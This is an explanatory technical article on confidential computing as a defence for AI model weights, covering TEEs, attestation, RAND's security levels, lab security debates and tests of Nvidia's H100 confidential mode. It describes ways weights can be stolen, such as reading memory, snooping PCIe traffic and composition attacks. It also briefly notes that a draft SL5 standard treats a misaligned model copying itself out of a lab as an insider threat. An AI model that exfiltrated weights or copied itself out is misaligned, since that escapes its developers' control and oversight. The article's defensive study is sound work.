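# Confidential computing as a protection for AI model weights

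## When model weights are unencrypted, and what confidential computing changes

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. A processor that supports it sets aside a region of memory that other software on the machine cannot read, and issues signed evidence of which program is running there. AI developers can use it to protect model weights, which they can encrypt on disk and on the network but normally have to decrypt to run the model. Without this protection, anyone with enough control over the server can then copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

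### Why one stolen copy is enough

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. To answer a prompt, a language model converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The order and layout of these operations make up the model's architecture. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the size of the largest models as between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. That many weights take up terabytes of storage.

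Most of the cost of a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of this, but needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

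After the theft, the developer cannot control the copy. Its monitoring and usage limits apply only on its own servers, and the thief's copy runs elsewhere. The developer also cannot recall the copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A thief may not even need a complete copy. RAND warns that a thief could copy each weight at a reduced precision of 4 bits and plausibly still have a good model. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parts for any given input, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

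Jason Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argued in the abstract of a conference talk that within two to five years AI models will catch security bugs before software ships, which would give defenders a permanent advantage over attackers. He argued that a leak of such a model's weights would reverse that advantage overnight. Clinton's company sells such models, and his forecast assumes that attackers have nothing comparable of their own.

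### From the disk into memory

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is travelling over a network, and data in use is in memory while a computer works on it. Data is routinely encrypted in the first two states, as Microsoft does on its cloud platform, Azure.

A copy of the weights passes through all three states when a developer starts a model on a new server. It begins as an encrypted file in a storage service, where someone who steals the disk can't read it without the key. The server fetches the file over an encrypted link, so someone eavesdropping on the network can't read it either. Then the program that runs the model obtains the key, decrypts the weights, writes them to memory and passes them to the accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that do most of the model's arithmetic. The weights stay there for as long as the server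 answers requests. Commercial models have to be available at all hours, so in practice some server always holds the weights unencrypted.

Software on an ordinary server runs in layers, and the lower layers can fully see and control the programs above them (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The program that runs the model is at the top. Beneath it is the operating system, whose core, the kernel, allocates memory to programs and can read all of it. A rented cloud server usually has a further layer, the hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical server and can normally read the memory of each. Administrators control these layers and can, for instance, save a program's memory to a file, a common step in debugging. Cohere, a language model developer, says in its *Security Model* documentation that the infrastructure provider can read anything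 in the host's memory unless confidential computing is in place.

An intruder who takes over the kernel, the hypervisor or an administrator's account can also read the unencrypted weights. Even strong encryption of the stored file doesn't prevent this, because the server has already decrypted the file.

### Isolation, memory encryption and attestation

Confidential computing is usually defined as protecting data in use by running the computation inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". This definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The Consortium is a Linux Foundation project of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers.

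A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware feature that isolates code and memory from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. An enclave is the isolated environment in which a program decrypts and uses the weights. It can be part of a program or a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. According to the Consortium, a TEE gives a level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code that works on it. These parties can include the host's operating system and hypervisor, the system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the infrastructure. The protection has to start in hardware because an attacker who controls a lower layer of software can bypass any safeguard in a higher one.

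Most current systems combine three mechanisms. The first is isolation, in which the processor blocks attempts to read or change the enclave's memory from outside, including those from the kernel or the hypervisor. The processor also disables debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces, which an outsider could otherwise use to follow the program step by step.

Memory encryption protects against attackers who bypass the processor, for example by removing the memory modules and reading them in another machine. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an encryption engine that encrypts data before it goes to memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it. The Consortium's definition does not require this encryption, though most TEEs use it.

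Attestation lets someone at a distance find out what is running in the enclave. It is a report, signed by the hardware, that states what hardware and which software are in use. The software appears in it as a measurement, a cryptographic hash of what the machine loaded into the enclave; a change to a single byte of the program produces a different hash. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The party that wants assurance, the verifier, sends the machine a fresh challenge.
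2. The trusted part of the hardware collects the measurements and signs them together with the challenge.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of software it has approved.
4. The verifier confirms that its own challenge is in the report, which rules out an old report that someone has recorded and replayed.

For model weights, the verifier is a key-release service, which hands the decryption key to the enclave only if the report passes.

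Together these mechanisms shrink the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary server, it includes the operating system, the hypervisor and, in effect, the honesty of every administrator. With an enclave, it is limited to the processor and its firmware, the attestation system, and the software inside the enclave. A confidential virtual machine has a larger trusted computing base than a small enclave because it contains its own operating system.

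Model owners must still trust the chip manufacturer. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a machine that offers no protection. This could trick a model owner into sending the key to a fake enclave, though it would not necessarily expose an enclave that is already running.

### The parties to a computation

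Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties when a model runs. The model owner owns the weights and is usually the organisation that trained the model. The data owner is the user who supplies the input and receives the output. The service provider is the cloud company or data-centre operator that runs the machines. It either rents them to the model owner to build on or offers access to models as a finished service.

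The model owner wants to keep the weights secret from the data owner and the service provider, and the data owner wants to keep the prompts and answers secret from the other two. The service provider wants to host the model while assuring both owners that it cannot read their secrets. A system may protect the weights, the user's data or both. Each protection needs its own design because the weights and the user's data reach the enclave by different routes.

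A developer with its own data centre is both model owner and service provider. In that case, an enclave protects the weights from the developer's own administrators and from anyone who has taken over their accounts.

### Why the weights have to be decrypted at all

An accelerator runs a model by multiplying numbers, and multiplying numbers encrypted in the ordinary way gives useless results. Homomorphic encryption schemes instead let a computer add and multiply encrypted values directly. Once decrypted, the result matches what the same operations would have given on the original values, though only approximately in the variant that suits language models. If homomorphic encryption were fast enough, a server could run a model without ever having its weights in readable form, and the owner would not need to trust a chip maker to keep them secret.

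Homomorphic encryption is still far too slow for large models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B took 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens and produce its first output token on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the same step needs about 2 trillion arithmetic operations (two per parameter per token), which an H100 can do in a few hundredths of a second. The encrypted run on one GPU is therefore thousands of times slower, and Llama-3-8B is perhaps a hundredth the size of the largest models.

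FHE inference times are falling. For the same model and prompt length on one H100, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,651.9 seconds with an older method and 366.4 seconds with its own. The three results come from different algorithms and settings, so they give only a rough idea of how fast the times are falling.

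Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights unencrypted on the server, and they state that they do not try to protect the weights. For a model owner, this is a larger problem than speed. Encrypting the weights too would require more computation, because most of the multiplications would then involve two encrypted values instead of one. The user could also decrypt any weights encrypted under the user's key, because in this design the user holds the secret key in order to read the answer.

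In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. This can hide the weights from the user and the prompt from the model owner. Allen and colleagues report that PUMA, which they call the state of the art for this approach, takes roughly five minutes per token on LLaMA-7B. They report an overhead of less than 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter model inside a TEE.

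According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, a TEE protects code as well as data. With homomorphic encryption alone, a server could carry out the wrong operations on the encrypted data, and the encryption would not reveal it. However, a TEE depends on its hardware and fails if the chip has a serious flaw or its maker is dishonest, whereas cryptographic methods rest mainly on mathematical assumptions.

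### The hardware since 2015

Intel released Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. SGX isolates part of a program in an enclave, so developers had to divide their software into protected and unprotected parts. Early chips reserved only about 128 megabytes for enclaves, which was enough for a cryptographic key but far too little for a large language model.

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which reached its server processors in 2017, instead encrypts the memory of an entire virtual machine, so existing software could run in it largely unchanged. Its successor SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) also protect entire virtual machines. According to Allen and colleagues, these two now dominate on servers, together with a later version of SGX that handles more memory. The newer designs can protect terabytes of memory, but to reach that size Intel and AMD adopted a simpler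 form of memory encryption than the original SGX had, and accepted weaker resistance to attackers with physical access to the hardware.

None of this covered the accelerator, where a large model's weights are held most of the time. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. Customers could try it in 2023, and it became generally available in June 2024. Allen and colleagues list the later H200 and the Blackwell generation as supporting it too. In mid-2024, around the time of the H100 mode's general release, RAND reported overwhelming agreement among the experts it consulted that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but judged the technology feasible in the near term and not yet ready for production.

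### What the technique does not claim

The Consortium sets a limited goal for confidential computing, which is to make reading an enclave's contents too costly or difficult to be viable for the machine's owner or operator. It acknowledges that no security is absolute and that a state may weigh the cost of an attack differently than a criminal would.

Confidential computing does not aim to keep a model available. A service provider that cannot read the weights can still switch off the server, cut its network connection or decline to start the enclave. The Consortium lists such attacks as out of scope for current hardware TEEs, so a model owner who must keep the model online needs other safeguards, such as contracts and spare capacity with a second provider.

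An enclave also doesn't make faulty code safe. Attestation establishes which program is running, but not whether that program has flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the enclave's program parses its input could let an attacker run code inside the enclave or extract its memory. If the approved program has such a bug, its measurement still matches the approved value, so the key-release service will give it the key to the weights.

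## Deciding which attackers the weights must be protected from

An enclave that keeps out a curious administrator may not stop an intelligence agency, which can open the server and probe its chips. Designers therefore need a threat model, a statement of which attackers and attacks the system must withstand, before they choose hardware or a data centre. AI developers and security specialists often describe the attackers in terms that RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

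### RAND's scale

RAND ranks attackers by the resources available for a single operation, such as money, skilled people, infrastructure and existing access to the target. It defines five categories of attacker, each with all the abilities of the weaker ones, and a security level to match each.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | None specified |
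| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | 8 |

RAND calls a layer independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed, and wants testers to attack each layer separately. An enclave can supply one such layer, but at SL4 a developer would still need three more that don't depend on the enclave.

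The scale draws on published evidence and on interviews with experts, whose number RAND gives as 32 in its methods chapter and 31 in its conclusion. More than half worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Eight were senior security staff, six held other senior posts, and four were independent experts who had previously worked at these companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

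With the experts' help, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and taking a building by force. It included a vector if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely to emerge, or if several testified to attacks that never became public. The experts then rated each vector from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, based on how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker categories and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals and its own employees may never have considered them.

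The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, supply chain attacks and side channels (signals, such as timing or radio emissions, that leak a machine's secrets). A state might use these attacks against an enclave, so the scores are least reliable for a designer who needs to stop a state.

Confidential computing helps against only some of the attacks on the list. It can stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in the hypervisor or logs in with an administrator's stolen password. It doesn't protect a second, less secure copy of the weights that the developer keeps elsewhere. It also doesn't prevent model distillation, in which an attacker sends a model many prompts and trains another model on the answers, because the answers leave the enclave legitimately. RAND stresses that extra investment against one category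 of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

RAND also cautions against judging a system by the cost of breaking into it, which is the measure the Confidential Computing Consortium uses to frame its goal. A state that has already paid to find an unknown software flaw can use it against another target for little extra money. The total cost of an attack therefore overstates how much an enclave would deter such a state.

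### The conditions that RAND attaches

RAND reports "overwhelming agreement" among the experts on only two points, confidential computing and the importance of modern, well-implemented security foundations. They disagreed about much else at the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

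One likely reason is that an enclave around a running model does not have to change how most employees work. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that experts expected to hamper productivity and collaboration. However, the experts endorsed confidential computing on the condition that it was implemented correctly, and the technology was not yet ready for production. RAND therefore lists it among the SL4 measures with the qualification "when available", and sets three conditions for using it to protect weights.

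The TEE must protect against physical attack by people who can touch the machine, such as a technician with legitimate access, a burglar, or soldiers who seize the data centre. At SL4, RAND also asks for enough guards and electronic controls to stop any one or two people from reaching the servers without further approval. But guards offer little protection if their employer is the attacker. According to RAND, confidential computing on GPUs had no protection against physical attack in 2024.

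At SL4, the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it. This prevents people from obtaining the key from wherever the developer would otherwise store it. At SL2, RAND accepts a key management system, a central service that stores keys and supplies them to approved users and programs. An attacker who took over that service, or bribed one of its administrators, could decrypt a stolen file of weights. Taken literally, the SL4 condition also rules out a key-release service that holds the key and sends it to each enclave that passes attestation, because a copy of the key then exists outside the enclave. A developer that uses such a service must protect it as carefully as the weights.

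RAND's remaining condition is that the TEE run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed, and that this code output only the model's response. This protects against the developer's own engineers, intruders using their accounts, and suppliers who hide malicious code in a software library. The auditors have to look for code that reveals the weights indirectly, as well as commands that copy them. RAND's example is a function that returns the weight at a given position, which an attacker could call repeatedly to obtain them all. An engineer could also extract the weights with code that runs the model with any loss function (a measure of the model's error) and returns the result.

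Signing gives little protection if one engineer can approve a change alone. RAND therefore requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code from SL3 up. At SL4 it adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

### What the laboratories have said

OpenAI called for similar hardware in the same year in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a 3 May post that proposes six measures to complement existing security controls. One is trusted computing for AI accelerators, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. A GPU would prove its identity cryptographically, and the weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded. This could keep the weights from an attacker who controls the rest of the server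 but not the GPU. OpenAI presented the measures as changes that infrastructure security would need, not as a description of its own data centres.

OpenAI later published a statement on security for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with national governments. In it, OpenAI promises that no individual or entity will gain access without its direct approval, a rule it says it will enforce partly through monitoring, auditing and governance. Requiring approval doesn't by itself prevent a data-centre administrator from gaining access without it.

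In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), the announcement of its paper with Pattern Labs, Anthropic says it is working on confidential computing to protect its weights against increasingly capable attackers of the kind RAND describes, and to prove to users that their data stays private. It calls the work early research and says it is too soon to predict which designs or features will come of it.

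The announced design could not yet, on its own, protect the weights from a compute provider that turned against Anthropic. Methods for sharing encrypted memory between a server and its accelerators were not well established, so Anthropic said it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor. The design could still limit the damage from an intruder in most of Anthropic's own serving software.

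In *Security*, a talk dated 30 May, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated which security levels frontier laboratories had reached, noting that nobody had stated them publicly. She thought most were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few of the most advanced might have been starting on SL4, and some seemed much further behind. She added that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice that RAND's measures rule out from SL2 upwards. Her estimate is more than a year old, and she co-leads a group that campaigns for stronger security. If she was right, most laboratories in mid-2025 had not reached the level at which RAND calls for confidential computing.

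### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit that wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It has since drafted requirements for that level, starting with those that take years to prepare. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary version dated March 2026, describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Such an attacker might spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades. Contributors include Clinton and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents.

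The draft's main case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Such a laboratory would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and rival states would have strong reasons to steal the model or sabotage the work. The draft therefore covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy. It also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory's systems as an insider threat, although this version contains no measures specific to that threat.

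The authors put every system with direct access to the weights into what they call a Weight Enclave. In their usage this is an isolated section of a network within a single facility, and not an enclave inside a TEE. The wider network has no outside connections, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave. Within these defences, confidential computing protects the weights if an attacker takes over a server or gets physical access to a chip. Thiergart and colleagues require the following of each accelerator:

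- It blocks the server's main processor from reading its protected memory, and even a privileged administrator on that server cannot override the block.
- It has an identity and a key store in hardware, and it can attest to its firmware and configuration. Accelerators authenticate one another before exchanging data.
- It encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators, so that tapping the connections between chips yields nothing readable.
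- It has tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and memory.
- It runs only signed code, down to the small programs that carry out individual steps of a model's arithmetic.

Signing these small programs one by one does not stop an attacker who controls the server from calling them in an order that gradually extracts the weights. The paper calls this a composition attack and suggests that firmware could accept only an approved sequence of steps. Alternatively, a developer could merge many steps into larger programs and verify that these do not leak data, alone or in combination.

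Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators do not yet provide sufficient protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the server's main processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Designing new security features into a chip takes years, so Thiergart and colleagues urge laboratories to approach manufacturers while the architecture can still change. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Laboratories would also have to test a sample of the chips they buy to confirm that memory isolation and attestation work and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

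A laboratory could not serve the public over the internet from such a network, because the draft prohibits external connections. For models that must stay online, RAND proposed an SL5 device modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that guard especially sensitive cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights inside a TEE with a tamperproof casing. It would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no existing implementation and considered SL5 as a whole unachievable then.

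### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

A threat model can also leave doubt about whom it covers, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did. The policy ties the company's security measures to the capabilities of its models. Under version 2.2, models above a certain capability had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard. Under that standard, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most theft attempts by groups including organised criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

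The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom the policy defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaching this commitment. He reasoned that a company's weights are no more secure than the compute providers that host them. In the discussion that followed, he said that a corporate espionage team with the support of a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get virtually unlimited physical access to the servers that run Claude.

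Clinton replied for Anthropic that the company applies its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that even high-level executives at the cloud providers could not extract the weights. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, added in May 2025, addressed this concern.

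Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that such an attack fell outside the policy. He counted people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorised access, and cited a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that he thought supported this. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. His main concern about models at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he did not think theft by a cloud provider added much to that risk. He acknowledged that it might with more capable models.

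Habryka objected that this stretched the word "insiders", which the people he had asked took to mean Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors. He estimated that the broader reading would increase the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to systems that process weights, which data-centre executives have whether or not they are authorised to see the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves and did not know why the policy put it differently. He said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

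Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers and made no exception for espionage teams at cloud companies. RAND also gives company employees as its example of an insider threat, although it does not limit the term to them. Habryka reported that Claude and Gemini gave the same interpretation of the policy as his, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot's answer can depend on how the user frames the question. He was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him.

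The attack seems unlikely, even by Habryka's estimates. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. One critic, Max Hodak, replied that the risk to Microsoft's market value if it got caught would far exceed any possible gain.

Habryka answered with a hypothetical company that owes 30% of its share price to having the best model. Stealing the weights raises its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points and carries a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1), so the theft is profitable only if getting caught would cost less than 30% of that value (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Hodak objected to treating this as an ordinary business calculation, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony, would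 send executives to prison and would permanently damage the company. Habryka pointed to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where he thought the company had much less to gain from fraud. Still, a criminal conviction could easily cost a company more than 30% of its value, and Habryka's calculation leaves out the executives' own risk of prison.

The definition matters less if the provider's staff cannot read the weights. Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the machines but lack authorised access would find the weights quite difficult to take. Anthropic's June 2025 announcement is firmer evidence of how well the weights were protected, since the company still relied on its providers for physical and hypervisor security. RAND's SL4 measures would require at least a separate room for the developer's hardware, which RAND suspected standard cloud services could not offer.

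An enclave that met all three of RAND's conditions would let a provider's technicians and executives reach the server but not read the weights. Until such an enclave exists, a developer that uses someone else's data centre can avoid this kind of dispute by listing the provider's staff by role in its threat model and stating whether it claims to be protected against each role. Remote administrators, technicians with physical access, and executives who can give orders to either group pose different risks.

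## Extending protection from the processor to the accelerator

A confidential virtual machine protects the memory attached to a server's main processor, the CPU. However, a running model's weights are in the memory of the accelerators, which are separate chips with their own firmware and debugging tools. If the accelerator is an ordinary GPU, an administrator who cannot read the virtual machine's memory can still read the weights from the GPU.

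A GPU computes with the weights, so it needs them unencrypted in its own memory, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's hardware by IBM Research and Ohio State University. Disks and network cards only store or forward data, so software in the virtual machine can encrypt the data before sending it to them.

The connection between the two chips is exposed as well. The CPU and GPU usually exchange data over PCIe, the standard link for attaching devices to a server. Hardware engineers commonly use analysers that record everything sent over this link. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research showing how to reconstruct models by snooping on PCIe and memory traffic.

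### From the virtual machine into GPU memory

In confidential mode, Nvidia's driver runs inside the virtual machine and starts by agreeing on a shared secret with the GPU. Both sides derive their encryption keys from this secret, with separate keys for different kinds of traffic and for each direction. The keys that Gu and colleagues list for an H100 add up to 44. By Nvidia's account, the weights then take the following route:

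1. The program in the virtual machine decrypts the weights into the machine's private memory. The CPU encrypts this memory, so the host sees only ciphertext.
2. The GPU cannot read the private memory. Nvidia's software therefore encrypts the weights again, with a key it shares with the GPU, and copies them to a "bounce buffer" that the host can also read. Only encryption protects them there.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the contents of the buffer over PCIe. The weights are still encrypted on the link.
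4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and writes it to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. From this point the weights are unencrypted, and access control alone keeps outsiders away from them.
5. The GPU's compute units read the weights and do the arithmetic. Once a unit has used the protected region, the hardware blocks it from any memory outside. Results leave through a copy engine, which encrypts them.

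Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the encryption. (Hopper is the generation of the H100 and H200, and Blackwell is its successor.) It uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, which attaches to each message a tag that exposes any change. Sender and receiver also count their messages and use the count in the encryption. An attacker who records a message and sends it again will fail, because the receiver's count has increased since the original message.

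Access control in step 4 has to cover every route into the GPU's memory. On an ordinary GPU, host administrators can read that memory directly over PCIe, but in confidential mode a firewall blocks them. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and restricts the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. It switches off performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing. A development mode leaves the counters on, so a model owner should not release a key to a GPU in that mode.

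*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected whenever they are on the CPU, the links or the GPU. This is accurate as long as "protected" doesn't mean "encrypted". The H100's memory chips share a package with the processor, and an attacker would have to open the package to tap the connection between them. Gu and colleagues exclude such attacks from the threat model and note that they carry a high risk of destroying the chip. Some GPUs use memory outside the package. According to Nvidia's release notes for a single-GPU Blackwell mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic with external video memory.

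Bounce buffers slow transfers because software has to encrypt and copy everything twice. Programmers also have to decide which data needs encryption, and they may miss some. A newer pair of standards, TDISP and IDE, would let an approved GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the standards. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for Nvidia's driver 590 still listed only bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026.

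Before sending any weights, the virtual machine must verify that it is connected to a genuine GPU in confidential mode. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU signs its attestation report with a second key, derived from the first and from measurements of its firmware. A verifier in the virtual machine traces the signature back to Nvidia's root certificate, checks with Nvidia whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain, and compares the report's measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia also runs a service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's. A key-release service should either require both reports or approve only virtual machine software that will not use an unverified GPU.

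### Native and bridged designs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish accelerators with "native" support, which have their own isolation, encryption and attestation, from accelerators that a designer has to "bridge" to an enclave on the CPU.

A native accelerator can be the only TEE in the system. It either generates the key to the weights or receives it from a service that has checked its attestation. The CPU passes on encrypted data that it cannot read, so a flaw in the host's software would not reveal the weights. This design has the smallest trusted computing base of those in the paper. However, the accelerator then has to process all confidential data, including doing work that normally runs on the CPU, such as converting a prompt into tokens. Nvidia's GPUs cannot work this way, because their confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

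Nvidia's approach uses two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the accelerator. The CPU enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. The main advantage is compatibility, since Nvidia designed the mode so that existing programs run unchanged. The weakness is that the weights are readable in two places. The virtual machine also controls the GPU's configuration, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can undermine the GPU's protection as well. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen publications since 2022 on flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines.

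Bridging is for accelerators that have no such features, or whose owner does not use them. The designer fences off the accelerator so that only the CPU enclave can reach it. This can be done in two ways:

- Hardware features in the CPU, or the hypervisor, reserve access to the accelerator for the enclave. For example, only the processor cores assigned to the enclave may communicate with the accelerator, and the memory that receives the weights can be written from outside but not read.
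- The whole virtual machine is the enclave, and the accelerator belongs to it. This needs no special handling, but it adds a full operating system to the trusted computing base.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight", because the weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Bridging also does not make a completely unprotected chip safe, because the accelerator still needs memory encryption, internal isolation and a way to switch off debugging. If the hypervisor restricts access to the accelerator, the model owner has to trust whoever controls the hypervisor. A bridged design can still stop an intruder in another program on the same server, but it is much weaker against the service provider, which can attach equipment to the link and may control the hypervisor.

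### What tests on an H100 found

Nvidia publishes part of its driver code but keeps the GPU's firmware and much of its other software secret, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how the confidential mode works. They added logging to the open parts of the driver, intercepted calls that the closed parts made to other software, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Their server had AMD processors and eight H100s, but they tested only one GPU because the server's software did not support several in confidential mode.

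In one experiment, researchers acted as a malicious host and read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte control area, four bytes at a time. Outside confidential mode, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million fields returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, returned something else. Nvidia has not documented what most of these fields do, so outsiders can't judge whether the exposure matters. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain what the fields do and why it needs to leave them readable.

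They then examined six routes by which the CPU and the GPU exchange data. Most commands and bulk data were encrypted, but some of the information around them was not:

- The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue headers readable. A malicious host can follow the activity. By changing the position markers in the queue, it might also get the GPU to skip, repeat or reorder commands.
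- Large transfers through the control processor take longer than small ones, and the host can measure the difference. The researchers logged 4,394 such transfers over the lifetime of a virtual machine.
- The driver signs its commands to wipe GPU memory, so the host cannot change them, but it does not encrypt them. The signal that a wipe has finished has no protection, and a host could tamper with it.

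These leaks reveal what the GPU is doing and allow some interference, but none of them exposes the weights. The researchers were less able to check how weights are transferred, because CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on its GPUs, handles the transfer and its relevant parts are closed source. They could see CUDA obtain encryption keys and call encryption functions, but they could only infer how the transfer ought to work and rated its security as unknown. The evidence that weights are encrypted on their way to the GPU therefore comes mainly from Nvidia.

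Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's security response team. They also found that newer drivers had two keys dedicated to memory wiping, whereas older ones reused a key from another function. The newer drivers used one key to sign the wiping commands. The other appeared to be meant for encrypting them, but the drivers did not yet use it.

### Links between GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so developers divide the weights among several. Within a server, Nvidia's GPUs communicate over NVLink, usually through switch chips. NVLink is proprietary and much faster than PCIe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between GPUs out of their analysis and treat the accelerator as a single device.

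Once a model is loaded, each GPU normally keeps a share of the weights, and the links between GPUs carry intermediate results. These results contain information about the user's prompt and can also reveal weights. Suppose a layer multiplies an input *x* with *n* entries by a weight matrix *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*. An attacker who records *x* and *y* for *n* linearly independent inputs can solve for *W*. In practice, a link usually carries the result of several operations, some of them nonlinear, which makes the calculation much harder. The weights may also cross NVLink during loading, if one GPU receives them and forwards them to the others.

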